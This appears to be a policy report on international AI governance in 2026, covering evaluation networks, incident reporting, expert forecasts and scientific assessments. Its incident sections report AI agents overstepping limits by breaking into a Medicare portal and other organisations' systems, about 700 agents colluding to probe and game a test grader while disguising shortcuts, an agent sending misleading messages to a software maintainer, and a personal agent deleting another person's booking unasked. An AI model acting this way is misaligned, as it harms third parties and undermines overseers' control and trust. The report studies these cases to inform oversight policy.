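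The network has begun to agree on such details. It met in Seoul in July 2026 and published guidance on automated evaluations, in which a program, often another AI model, scores the answers without a person judging each one. According to the Australian Government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), the guidance is mainly for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. No institute or developer has to follow it.

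China is not a member, but its companies make many of the leading open-weight models, which members can download and test without China's permission. In July 2026, for example, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it was behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. They had no Chinese partner to confirm or dispute the result, and a finding that both sides had produced together would be harder for either government to dismiss.

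Common methods also have drawbacks. If every institute uses the same test, they will all miss the same problems, and developers can train their models to pass it. A sensible compromise would be to use common tests for comparisons while each institute keeps some private tests in its own language.

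## Incidents that crossed borders

Unlike tests, whose conditions are chosen in advance, incidents are unplanned. In 2026 there were enough of them to change what the Australian and British governments intended to do about AI.

A *case report* is a detailed account of one event. It can prove that a kind of harm is possible and show how institutions responded, including who noticed, whom they told and how long they took. But it can't show how often such events happen, because it leaves out the times when agents did their work without breaking into anything.

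### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November at a senator's request. Dates here are in Australian time. Some accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still the 18th in the United States.

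| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of old test and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
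| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a security flaw |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cyber security officials learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that its model had read parts of some internal files and left a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records or passwords. Albanese also described the direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government has not published its full review, so outsiders can't check either statement.

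At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts before it spoke to anyone affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also told the committee that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for a technical contact. Most worryingly, he agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

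### What would have shortened the delay

OpenAI notified Australia 83 days after the breach. It took up to 54 days to notice the breach and then at least 29 days to report it. The Australian government took another nine days to inform the senior officials who needed to know.

A reporting deadline normally starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so it could have shortened only the 29 days OpenAI took to report the breach after noticing it. Counting from 12 August, a 24-hour deadline would have saved 28 days, a 72-hour deadline 26 days, and a 15-day deadline 14 days. Albanese complained about how long OpenAI took to alert his government, but the company had taken nearly twice as long to notice the breach.

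Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches its models in real time during training and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this system let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. This is a single case, described by OpenAI itself, but it suggests that a law should require developers to look for incidents as well as report them. Otherwise a company that doesn't check its records would never have to report an incident, because it wouldn't be aware of any.

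Australia could address what went wrong in the last nine days by giving developers one emergency contact, staffed at all hours by people who know which ministers and agencies to call. This would not require a treaty or a foreign company's consent.

On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, and Albanese told reporters that they included mandatory reporting by AI companies. But the third recommendation was only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government has nonetheless announced that it will introduce a law in 2027 and set up a regulator that can penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models. A deadline in hours or days would be easier to enforce than "rapidly". The government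 is also considering a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from doing harm.

### Hugging Face and the tests that went wrong

OpenAI found the Australian breach only because it was looking for similar breaches. From 11 to 13 July 2026, its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

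Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, summarise what OpenAI and METR found when they investigated. The agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic grader worked so that they could make answers they had reached by a shortcut look legitimate. They were guarding against a check that the grader did not perform.

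OpenAI's first report said that the agents were trying to find the test's solutions. Later investigations corrected this and found that the trouble had started earlier and involved many more agents. An OpenAI team had seen some of the unauthorised communication in late May but had not understood how serious it was. A government that receives a report within a day or two should therefore expect parts of it to be wrong. The practical answer is to require a short notice immediately and a fuller one later. This fits the lesson Kwon drew from the Medicare case, that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

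The Hugging Face attack is the most serious OpenAI has found, but it is a poor example of a cross-border incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) describes Hugging Face as an American firm, so the developer and the direct victim were both in the United States.

Other developers then disclosed cases of their own. Anthropic reviewed its past tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were misconfigured and online. One older model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest of the tests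 to April. In August, Meta announced that one of its models had hacked an outside organisation during a security test, and it too blamed a configuration error, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations after rogue AI agent incidents* (2026).

Britain's AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to measure what they could do. One agent tried to get harmful code into a real public software project and sent misleading messages to its maintainer. Because a government body was responsible for the test, a reporting law that covers only companies would not have applied to the incident.

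Lu and Bengio also describe a case that happened outside testing. An Australian asked a personal agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent removed the person at the front of the list and then could not restore the booking. The harm was trivial, but the user was an ordinary customer who had never asked the agent to remove anybody.

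In late November, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took some of its online services offline as a precaution after an attack. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. His inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than OpenAI had about its own agents. Investigators can't determine from speed alone which model the attackers used or what country they were in.

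### Who has to report, and to whom

Governments have begun to write reporting requirements for AI, but they differ in what triggers a report, how soon it is due and who receives it.

| Arrangement | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Are other countries told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (upcoming) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | The authority in the member state where the incident happened | The EU's own institutions and members |
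| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident involving the model | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Within the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Mainly injury, death or catastrophic harm; also some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No duty to tell them |
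| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A serious safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours | The state government | No duty to tell them |
| British cyber security bill | A serious attack on an essential service, data centre or IT provider | 24 hours | British authorities | Not its main purpose |
| OECD incident monitor | News coverage | None | Anyone who visits the website | Yes, once the news is public |
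| OpenAI's voluntary practice | Unauthorised activity by its own agents | None fixed | The affected organisation, and sometimes the public | Only if a victim is there |

OpenAI has its headquarters in California, so SB 53 is the obvious law to apply to the Medicare case, but it probably would not have required a report. The breach injured nobody, and nothing suggests that it raised the risk of a catastrophe. Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had 15 days to report to an emergency office in California, which would have had no duty to notify the Australian government. The Hugging Face attack comes closer to requiring a report, because some of those agents had tested ways to disguise what they were doing.

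The European rules might not have helped either, because the duty for high-risk systems covers products on the European market, and the Medicare agent was an internal model that broke into an Australian website. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they had been free to decide whether to notify anyone, and that they would welcome a law.

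The British bill described in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* has a different weakness in a case like this, because it puts the duty to report on the organisation under attack. Services Australia didn't know that anyone had broken in, so a 24-hour rule for victims would have produced no report. Duties on victims are still useful when attackers use AI deliberately, because a criminal will not report the attack and the developer may never learn what its customer did.

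The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of AI incidents. Researchers can use it to compare cases from many countries, but it can't provide early warning. The Medicare breach could not have appeared there until a journalist or politician made it public, more than three months after it happened.

Most of these arrangements also barely cover *near misses*, events that could have caused harm but did not. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a committee of researchers and companies, many of them Chinese, defines an AI incident by its consequences, such as injury, disruption, lost property or an infringement of rights. Neither the agent's failed attempt on the first Australian health agency nor the odd behaviour that OpenAI's staff saw in May would count under that definition. Yet the May episode was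 the best chance anyone had to prevent the July attack. The British government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026).

A very broad definition also causes problems, because officials will stop reading reports if they get one every time an agent opens the wrong web page. One solution is to let developers report near misses in batches, perhaps monthly, and to keep the 24-hour deadline for cases in which an agent has reached somebody else's system.

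Many governments have no functioning system of either kind. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. It found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The alert channel between the United States and China covers only those two governments, so it would not have helped Australia.

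### Whether these cases call for cooperation

Governments might be able to prevent some cross-border AI incidents without acting together. Several of these incidents came from badly configured tests, and Kwon called the Australian breach "not super-sophisticated". The United States could require developers to isolate their tests properly and monitor them while they run, and Australia could secure its websites. Each country could act alone, and either measure might have prevented the Medicare breach.

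Advocates of cooperation can reply that the victim and the evidence were in different jurisdictions. The portal belonged to Australia, while the American company that developed the agent had the records of what it had done. Australian investigators could hardly demand records of a breach they had not noticed. American regulators could have demanded them more easily, but had little reason to ask about a foreign health website.

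This reply is correct, but a national law with a 24-hour deadline would have saved the same four weeks as an international agreement with that deadline. OpenAI wants to do business in Australia, which gives the Australian parliament a good deal of power over it. The argument for cooperation is stronger when a country is small enough that a developer could afford to leave, or when the developer that caused the incident sells nothing in the affected country. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no developer with records to share, and police in several countries would have to work together as they do on other cybercrime.

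Cooperation would also help governments spot patterns across incidents. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Each organisation learned of its own case, but only OpenAI was certain to see them all. Lu and Bengio argue that no single country or organisation can observe enough failures to identify every emerging risk. They propose that countries record incidents in a common format, so that trusted bodies can combine the data without exposing trade secrets or personal details.

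A common format would also help developers. A company whose agent has broken into systems in 20 countries should not have to spend the first day working out each country's definition of "serious". The *Terms of Reference* that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) gave Australia's rapid review mention that Australia is already working with other countries on common standards for reporting safety incidents.

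The 2026 incidents are fairly good evidence for the least demanding kind of cooperation, namely shared definitions, emergency contacts and routine sharing of warnings. They are much weaker evidence for an international limit on model capabilities. If OpenAI had kept its agent away from other people's systems, the agent would not have breached Medicare, however capable it was. Lu and Bengio do think the cases reveal the goals agents pursue when nothing outside the model stops them, and that is a reason to worry about future agents that are harder to contain. But past breaches can't settle how soon such agents might arrive.

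### Incidents that nobody counts

The public learns of an AI incident only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system was involved and decides to disclose it. Some cases are lost at each step, and not at random. This *selection bias* makes counts of incidents very hard to compare.

Suppose one developer's agents cause 100 incidents in a year, and it finds and publishes 80 of them. Another developer's agents cause 400, but it finds only 40 and publishes 20. Judged by published incidents, the second developer looks four times safer, although its agents caused four times as many. Real counts also depend on how much each developer finds and publishes. OpenAI is searching around 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. A company that spent nothing on such a search would find far fewer incidents and have fewer to publish.

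Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government website. This is better evidence than an absence of reports, because the company looked for breaches. The evidence would be stronger if an outsider had checked how well the search finds them, for example by planting known incidents in the data and counting how many it found.

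Counts can also rise without any change in the danger. In late September, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (Reuters, in Business Standard, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had breached at least four Australian government sites. By the October hearing, the figure was at least five. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attackers may have become that much more active, but victims may also have become better at recognising AI, or more willing to report it after months of news about rogue agents.

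A government that wants to know how common these incidents are needs to compare them with the number of runs in which they could have happened. Dividing 100 organisations by the billions of test and training runs in OpenAI's review gives a tiny figure that means very little, because many of those runs may have had no internet access and reviewers have not finished checking the rest. A more useful figure would be the number of incidents of a given severity per million checked runs with internet access. Regulators could require developers to report that figure every few months, using the same definitions.

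They would also have to be careful about how they punish companies that disclose incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI has started to publish incidents voluntarily, beginning with six in September under a new disclosure framework. If each disclosure brings a fine and a parliamentary hearing, while companies that do not look for incidents face neither, others will learn not to look. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, usually with protection from penalties if the mistake was unintentional and not a crime. An AI regulator could do the same for incidents that a developer finds and reports promptly, and keep its heaviest penalties for companies that hide incidents or fail to look for them.

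## Forecasts, surveys and international scientific assessments

Incident records cover harms that have already happened. A government deciding whether to build up its defences or negotiate a treaty also needs to estimate what AI will be able to do in three or ten years, and for that it depends on expert judgement. It can survey many experts for numerical forecasts or ask a committee of experts to write down what they agree on.

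### When experts expect general AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, has collected forecasts about AI since 2025 through a survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its *Introducing LEAP* describes a plan to question the same people for three years, in a panel that includes AI scientists, people in the industry, economists and policy researchers. For comparison, the institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 *superforecasters*, people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. Most surveys of AI researchers question a new sample each time, so the average can change because different people answered. With a fixed panel, researchers can see who changed their mind.

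The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. One question was about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

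The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this would happen, the experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI without saying that it assumes AGI arrives this century, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts think it is. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two questions, which may come from different people.

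A 20% chance by 2039 is still high for something that could change the whole economy within the working life of most civil servants. AI could also become dangerous long before it meets this definition, since a model could take over company networks without being able to outperform the best tax lawyers.

The experts expect AI to have a large impact, and most expect it to be good. On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 its impact will be comparable to that of electricity, and another 35% chance that it will be greater, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. In addition, 57.5% of experts predicted that AI would have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

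### How well the forecasts have done

In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a hard programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

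That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weaker support for it than it looks. The test's problems change regularly, and GPT-5.2 was scored on a set of only 15. It solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The 95% interval for the model's long-run success rate runs from about 12% to 62%, so the forecast falls just inside it. According to a note under the institute's article, earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though no single model had solved more than one. GPT-5.2 therefore solved only two problems that no earlier model had solved.

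The better evidence is that forecasters keep underestimating AI progress. A September 2025 paper from the institute found that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other tests. In spring 2026, the panel did so again when it predicted how METR's time horizon for software tasks would grow. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so more than four-fifths of the expected growth had occurred within three weeks.

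The experts' longer forecast seems cautious for the same reason. The median expert gave an even chance that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Growing from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four to seven months, it would reach eight hours in 10 to 17 months, sometime in 2027. The experts must therefore expect progress to slow down a lot. They may be right, since chips, electricity or data could run short, but a government that relies on their forecast is assuming this slowdown will happen.

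Surveys of AI researchers go back further and also show expected AGI dates moving earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a median date of 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in one from 2023. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes the researchers' past estimates as too pessimistic about what AI would be able to do, for example in simple programming.

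The fact that forecasters underestimate AI's test scores doesn't prove that they also expect AGI too late. Models might keep improving on programming problems while remaining poor at the untidy parts of most jobs. Forecasters have also long tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. Respondents to the 2023 survey put it 24 years away, and so did the experts in 2026. Both groups may have reached the same interval by weighing the evidence, but the match is some reason to suspect that they were repeating the usual forecast.

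The wording of a question also affects the answer. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 25% chance of AGI by the early 2030s but only a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. These answers are hard to reconcile, because a machine that can do everything could do an AI researcher's job.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. Someone who answers "30%" is predicting the panel's vote, not giving the scenario a 30% chance of happening. The institute corrected its report after critics pointed this out. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) also argues that even the "slow progress" scenario described something close to AGI, which left people who expected less with no suitable answer.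 The AGI question of 2026 likewise asks what most of the panel will agree on. This is a sensible way to settle an argument about a vague term, but it makes the forecasts partly predictions of how willing panelists will be to change their minds.

### What a government can do when experts disagree

Expert opinion varies widely around the median forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. A minister who consults a single adviser therefore sees only about half of the uncertainty, and may come to a different view depending on which adviser they choose.

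Disagreement among experts does not justify doing nothing or picking the expert one likes, though politicians sometimes treat it as if it did. Suppose one expert gives a danger a 2% chance of being real and another gives it 40%, and both think there is an even chance that clear evidence would come too late. By the formula that compares acting now with waiting, the first expert should want an immediate precaution if the possible harm is more than 99 times its cost, and the second if the harm is more than 4 times its cost. If the harm would be 200 times the cost, both should support the precaution, and if it would be only twice the cost, neither should. Their disagreement affects the decision only when the harm would be between 4 and 99 times the cost.

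A government can often act without deciding which estimate is right. It should begin with measures that would be worthwhile even if the sceptics' estimate were correct, such as incident reporting and better computer security. For expensive measures that are worthwhile only if the higher estimate is correct, it should find out what evidence would lead the two sides to agree.

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a small pilot survey in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen if models achieved certain results in tests of AI research. People disagree about whether AI that can automate this research would transform the economy. A test is worth funding if both sides would change their forecasts after the same result, but more testing won't settle their dispute if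 they would interpret that result in opposite ways. Because the survey was so small, its numbers matter less than its method, which governments could easily copy.

### The International AI Safety Report

Forecasts give a government probabilities but little information about the research behind them. International scientific assessments are supposed to provide that information. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report (2026) to carry out the mandate from Bletchley Park, and the government's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. The second edition, published on 3 February 2026, is 220 pages long.

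A team of more than 30 people, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the report. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the companies that sent comments. The writers had full discretion over the text, so no reviewer could veto any of it. The published list of countries that nominated advisers includes China but not the United States, although many of the writers work at American institutions.

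The writing team included people who had publicly disagreed with each other. Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper, who led the two sides of the academic dispute about evidence-based policy, both contributed, as did Sayash Kapoor, who had called estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe meaningless. A description of the evidence that all three could work on is more useful to a government than one written by people who share the same view.

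In the second edition of their report, Bengio and colleagues sort the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions. They find that criminals already use AI for fraud and cyberattacks, but that systematic data on how often this happens is scarce. They consider it plausible that progress will slow down, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They are honest about the uncertainty, but such a wide range gives a government little help in choosing between plans. They also used scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, so the report shares some of the problems of those forecasts.

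The 2026 edition covers less than the first. It concentrates on risks from the most capable models and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly because a new UN panel was going to cover such topics.

### The UN panel and its mandate

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in Resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025. The idea came from an advisory body that, according to Minkara (2026), had spent nearly a year studying gaps in international discussions of AI. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

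The panel's members come from 37 countries. The United States and China have two members each, together 10% of the seats, although their institutions produced 88% of the notable models of 2025. The panel therefore represents people affected by AI better than it represents AI developers. Members serve in their personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government.

The panel must summarise existing research once a year without recommending policies. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which it interprets as also excluding the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. This is a serious gap for international cooperation, because military advantage is one of the main reasons states might race to develop AI. Governments need other sources for evidence about autonomous weapons or an AI arms race.

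The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel had first met in March, which left about three months to prepare the report. In that time it held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. It planned to consult outside experts more widely after publication. The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, went through several rounds of outside review before publication.

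The panel's main finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. The panel also reports benefits, which usually depended on more than the AI itself. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that diabetes can cause. The screening saved people's sight because an existing network of clinics could treat them.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Bengio's co-chair, told reporters that the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Members did not have to endorse every sentence. Requiring consensus makes the findings more credible, particularly when the panel includes people from Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, whose governments agree on little.

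But consensus comes late, and a consensus text can leave out the worst possibilities just because they are uncertain. In 2007, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) left a possible acceleration in polar ice flow out of its projected range for sea-level rise, because published research could not yet support a number. The IPCC explained the omission, but many readers saw only the range. Similarly, a danger may still be large even if the UN panel says little about it in its report.

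### What the UN panel does not know

The panel lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- Nobody can say whether AI's productivity gains in particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies.
- The effect on jobs is unclear. Young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect.
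- AI is lowering the expertise that people need to develop biological agents, but the panel cannot say how far this raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic.
- There are no standard measurements of the energy, water, minerals and waste that AI accounts for over its whole life cycle.
- Researchers do not fully understand the effects of the supply chain, which runs from mines to discarded hardware.
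- There is little evidence that the rules and agreements for governing AI work in practice.
- Studies give snapshots of how AI affects individuals, but not of how those effects add up across a society.

The sixth gap is the most awkward for governments, because a government may be convinced that a danger is real and still have no good evidence about which rule would reduce it. Dozens of laws, standards and company policies already exist, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that they rarely include measurement of their effects. Many are too new to have a record, but governments could avoid having the same problem in five years by writing an evaluation into each new rule and collecting baseline data before it takes effect.

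The third gap fits the biology trial with beginners, which was too small to settle the question. The panel's wording is therefore reasonable. It would be a mistake to quote only the first half as proof of danger, or only the second half as proof of safety.

### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) addresses the narrower question of what AI safety researchers should study next. It came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, and of government institutes in Britain, Japan and South Korea. It was not adopted by a UN vote, and nobody claims that it represents governments.

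The first edition, in 2025, covered how to assess risks, build safer systems and control them once they are running. The second adds *societal resilience*, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that other measures do not prevent. For biological risks, for example, the contributors want better uplift studies and worldwide screening of DNA orders. They also want research on open-weight models, which they estimate to be 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and on how to check safety work that companies have handed over to AI systems. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task requires and making sure people can interrupt it.

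The agreement between employees of rival American and Chinese companies is encouraging, but a list of research topics is one of the easier things to agree on. People can want better tests whether they think a catastrophe is likely or nearly impossible, and the list does not oblige any company to slow down. People who attend a conference on AI safety also probably already thought that safety research deserves more money.

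The contributors write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. This may be the most useful finding for policymakers. It agrees with what investigators learned about the badly isolated tests of 2026, and suggests that governments can set some basic rules without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

The three assessments agree on many points, including that capabilities are growing quickly and that safeguards lag behind. Governments should not count this agreement as three separate confirmations. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Casper helped write both the report and the Singapore Consensus, and two members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the report. The UN panel also cites the report for some claims,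 such as that companies largely design their own safety tests. Some overlap is unavoidable in a small field, but a blind spot shared by Bengio and his closest colleagues could appear in all three documents.

### Comparison with the climate panel

People who wanted a UN panel on AI often pointed to the IPCC, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The two bodies work quite differently, as the table shows.

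| Body | Who writes | What governments do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Scientists whom its bureaus select, mainly from government nominations | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries | Every six to seven years |
| UN panel on AI | The panel's 40 members, with drafting staff who answer to them | Appoint the members, but do not review or approve the text | Every year, with briefs in between |
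| International AI Safety Report | A team of over 30 under a chair | Nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | Every year, with updates in between |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 conference contributors | Singapore organises it, and staff of some governments contribute | Yearly so far |

The IPCC's procedure is slow because government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, but a government that has accepted a sentence finds it hard to deny the science later. The procedure also lets governments remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014, delegates cut charts that grouped countries' emissions by income from the summary of a report on reducing emissions, though the charts stayed in the full report. The approval process has become harder as climate change has become more political, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape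 Global Governance*.

Line-by-line approval by governments would suit AI poorly, because a text about frontier models that took six years to agree would describe models no longer in use. But without approval, no government has committed itself to the UN panel's findings, and one that dislikes them can say it never agreed to them.

### Independence and political legitimacy

Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He argues that a scientific body for governments needs both political legitimacy, which comes from responding to their priorities, and scientific credibility, which comes from the freedom to report unwelcome findings. Too much government interference undermines trust in the science, but governments that have no part in it may ignore the results.

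When governments set up the panel, they disagreed about how much influence they should have over it. Developing countries wanted some say in its administration and a larger role in choosing experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. They could not settle the details, so they passed a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel should make its rules. Nearly everyone agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel, but four of its 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States. Four members are too few to control the panel, and they probably know things about frontier models that university researchers do not. The panel should still publish the interests each member declares and which discussions each member sits out.

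The United States raised a more basic objection when it voted against the appointments, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. Supporters can reply that the panel dictates nothing, since it can't pass rules, inspect companies or even recommend a policy. Its press office states that the UN does not review or approve its findings, and two of its members are American. A government that fears UN control of AI has less reason to worry about this panel, which reviews research, than about a regulator.

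This reply is mostly convincing, but a body can influence policy without recommending any. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, doubts that the panel's work can be as non-political as it claims. He points out that the panel discusses how states should attract private investment and build computing capacity, and that it treats the spread of AI as something to support. That could make poorer countries more dependent on the companies whose power worries the panel. McNeil and the American government want different things, but both can point to places where the panel goes beyond describing evidence. For example, the panel writes that "proactive investment is needed" in AI for languages and cultures that current systems neglect, which is a recommendation, even if many people would agree with it.

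The panel could answer both critics by separating its findings more strictly from its suggestions and recording where members disagreed. It could also involve governments without giving them a veto by inviting their written comments, publishing them with its replies, and keeping the final decision for itself. These changes might not win over the United States, which objects to the UN having this role at all. The report could still be useful to the 117 states that voted for the panel, many of which cannot test a frontier model themselves.

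### How fast an annual report ages

The doubling time of four to seven months for software tasks gives a rough idea of how outdated an assessment becomes before the next one appears. Over a year, doubling every four months gives growth by a factor of 2^(12/4), or 8, and doubling every seven months gives 2^(12/7), or about 3.3.

| Time between publications | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
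|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 months | 5.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 7 years | About 2 million times | About 4,000 times |

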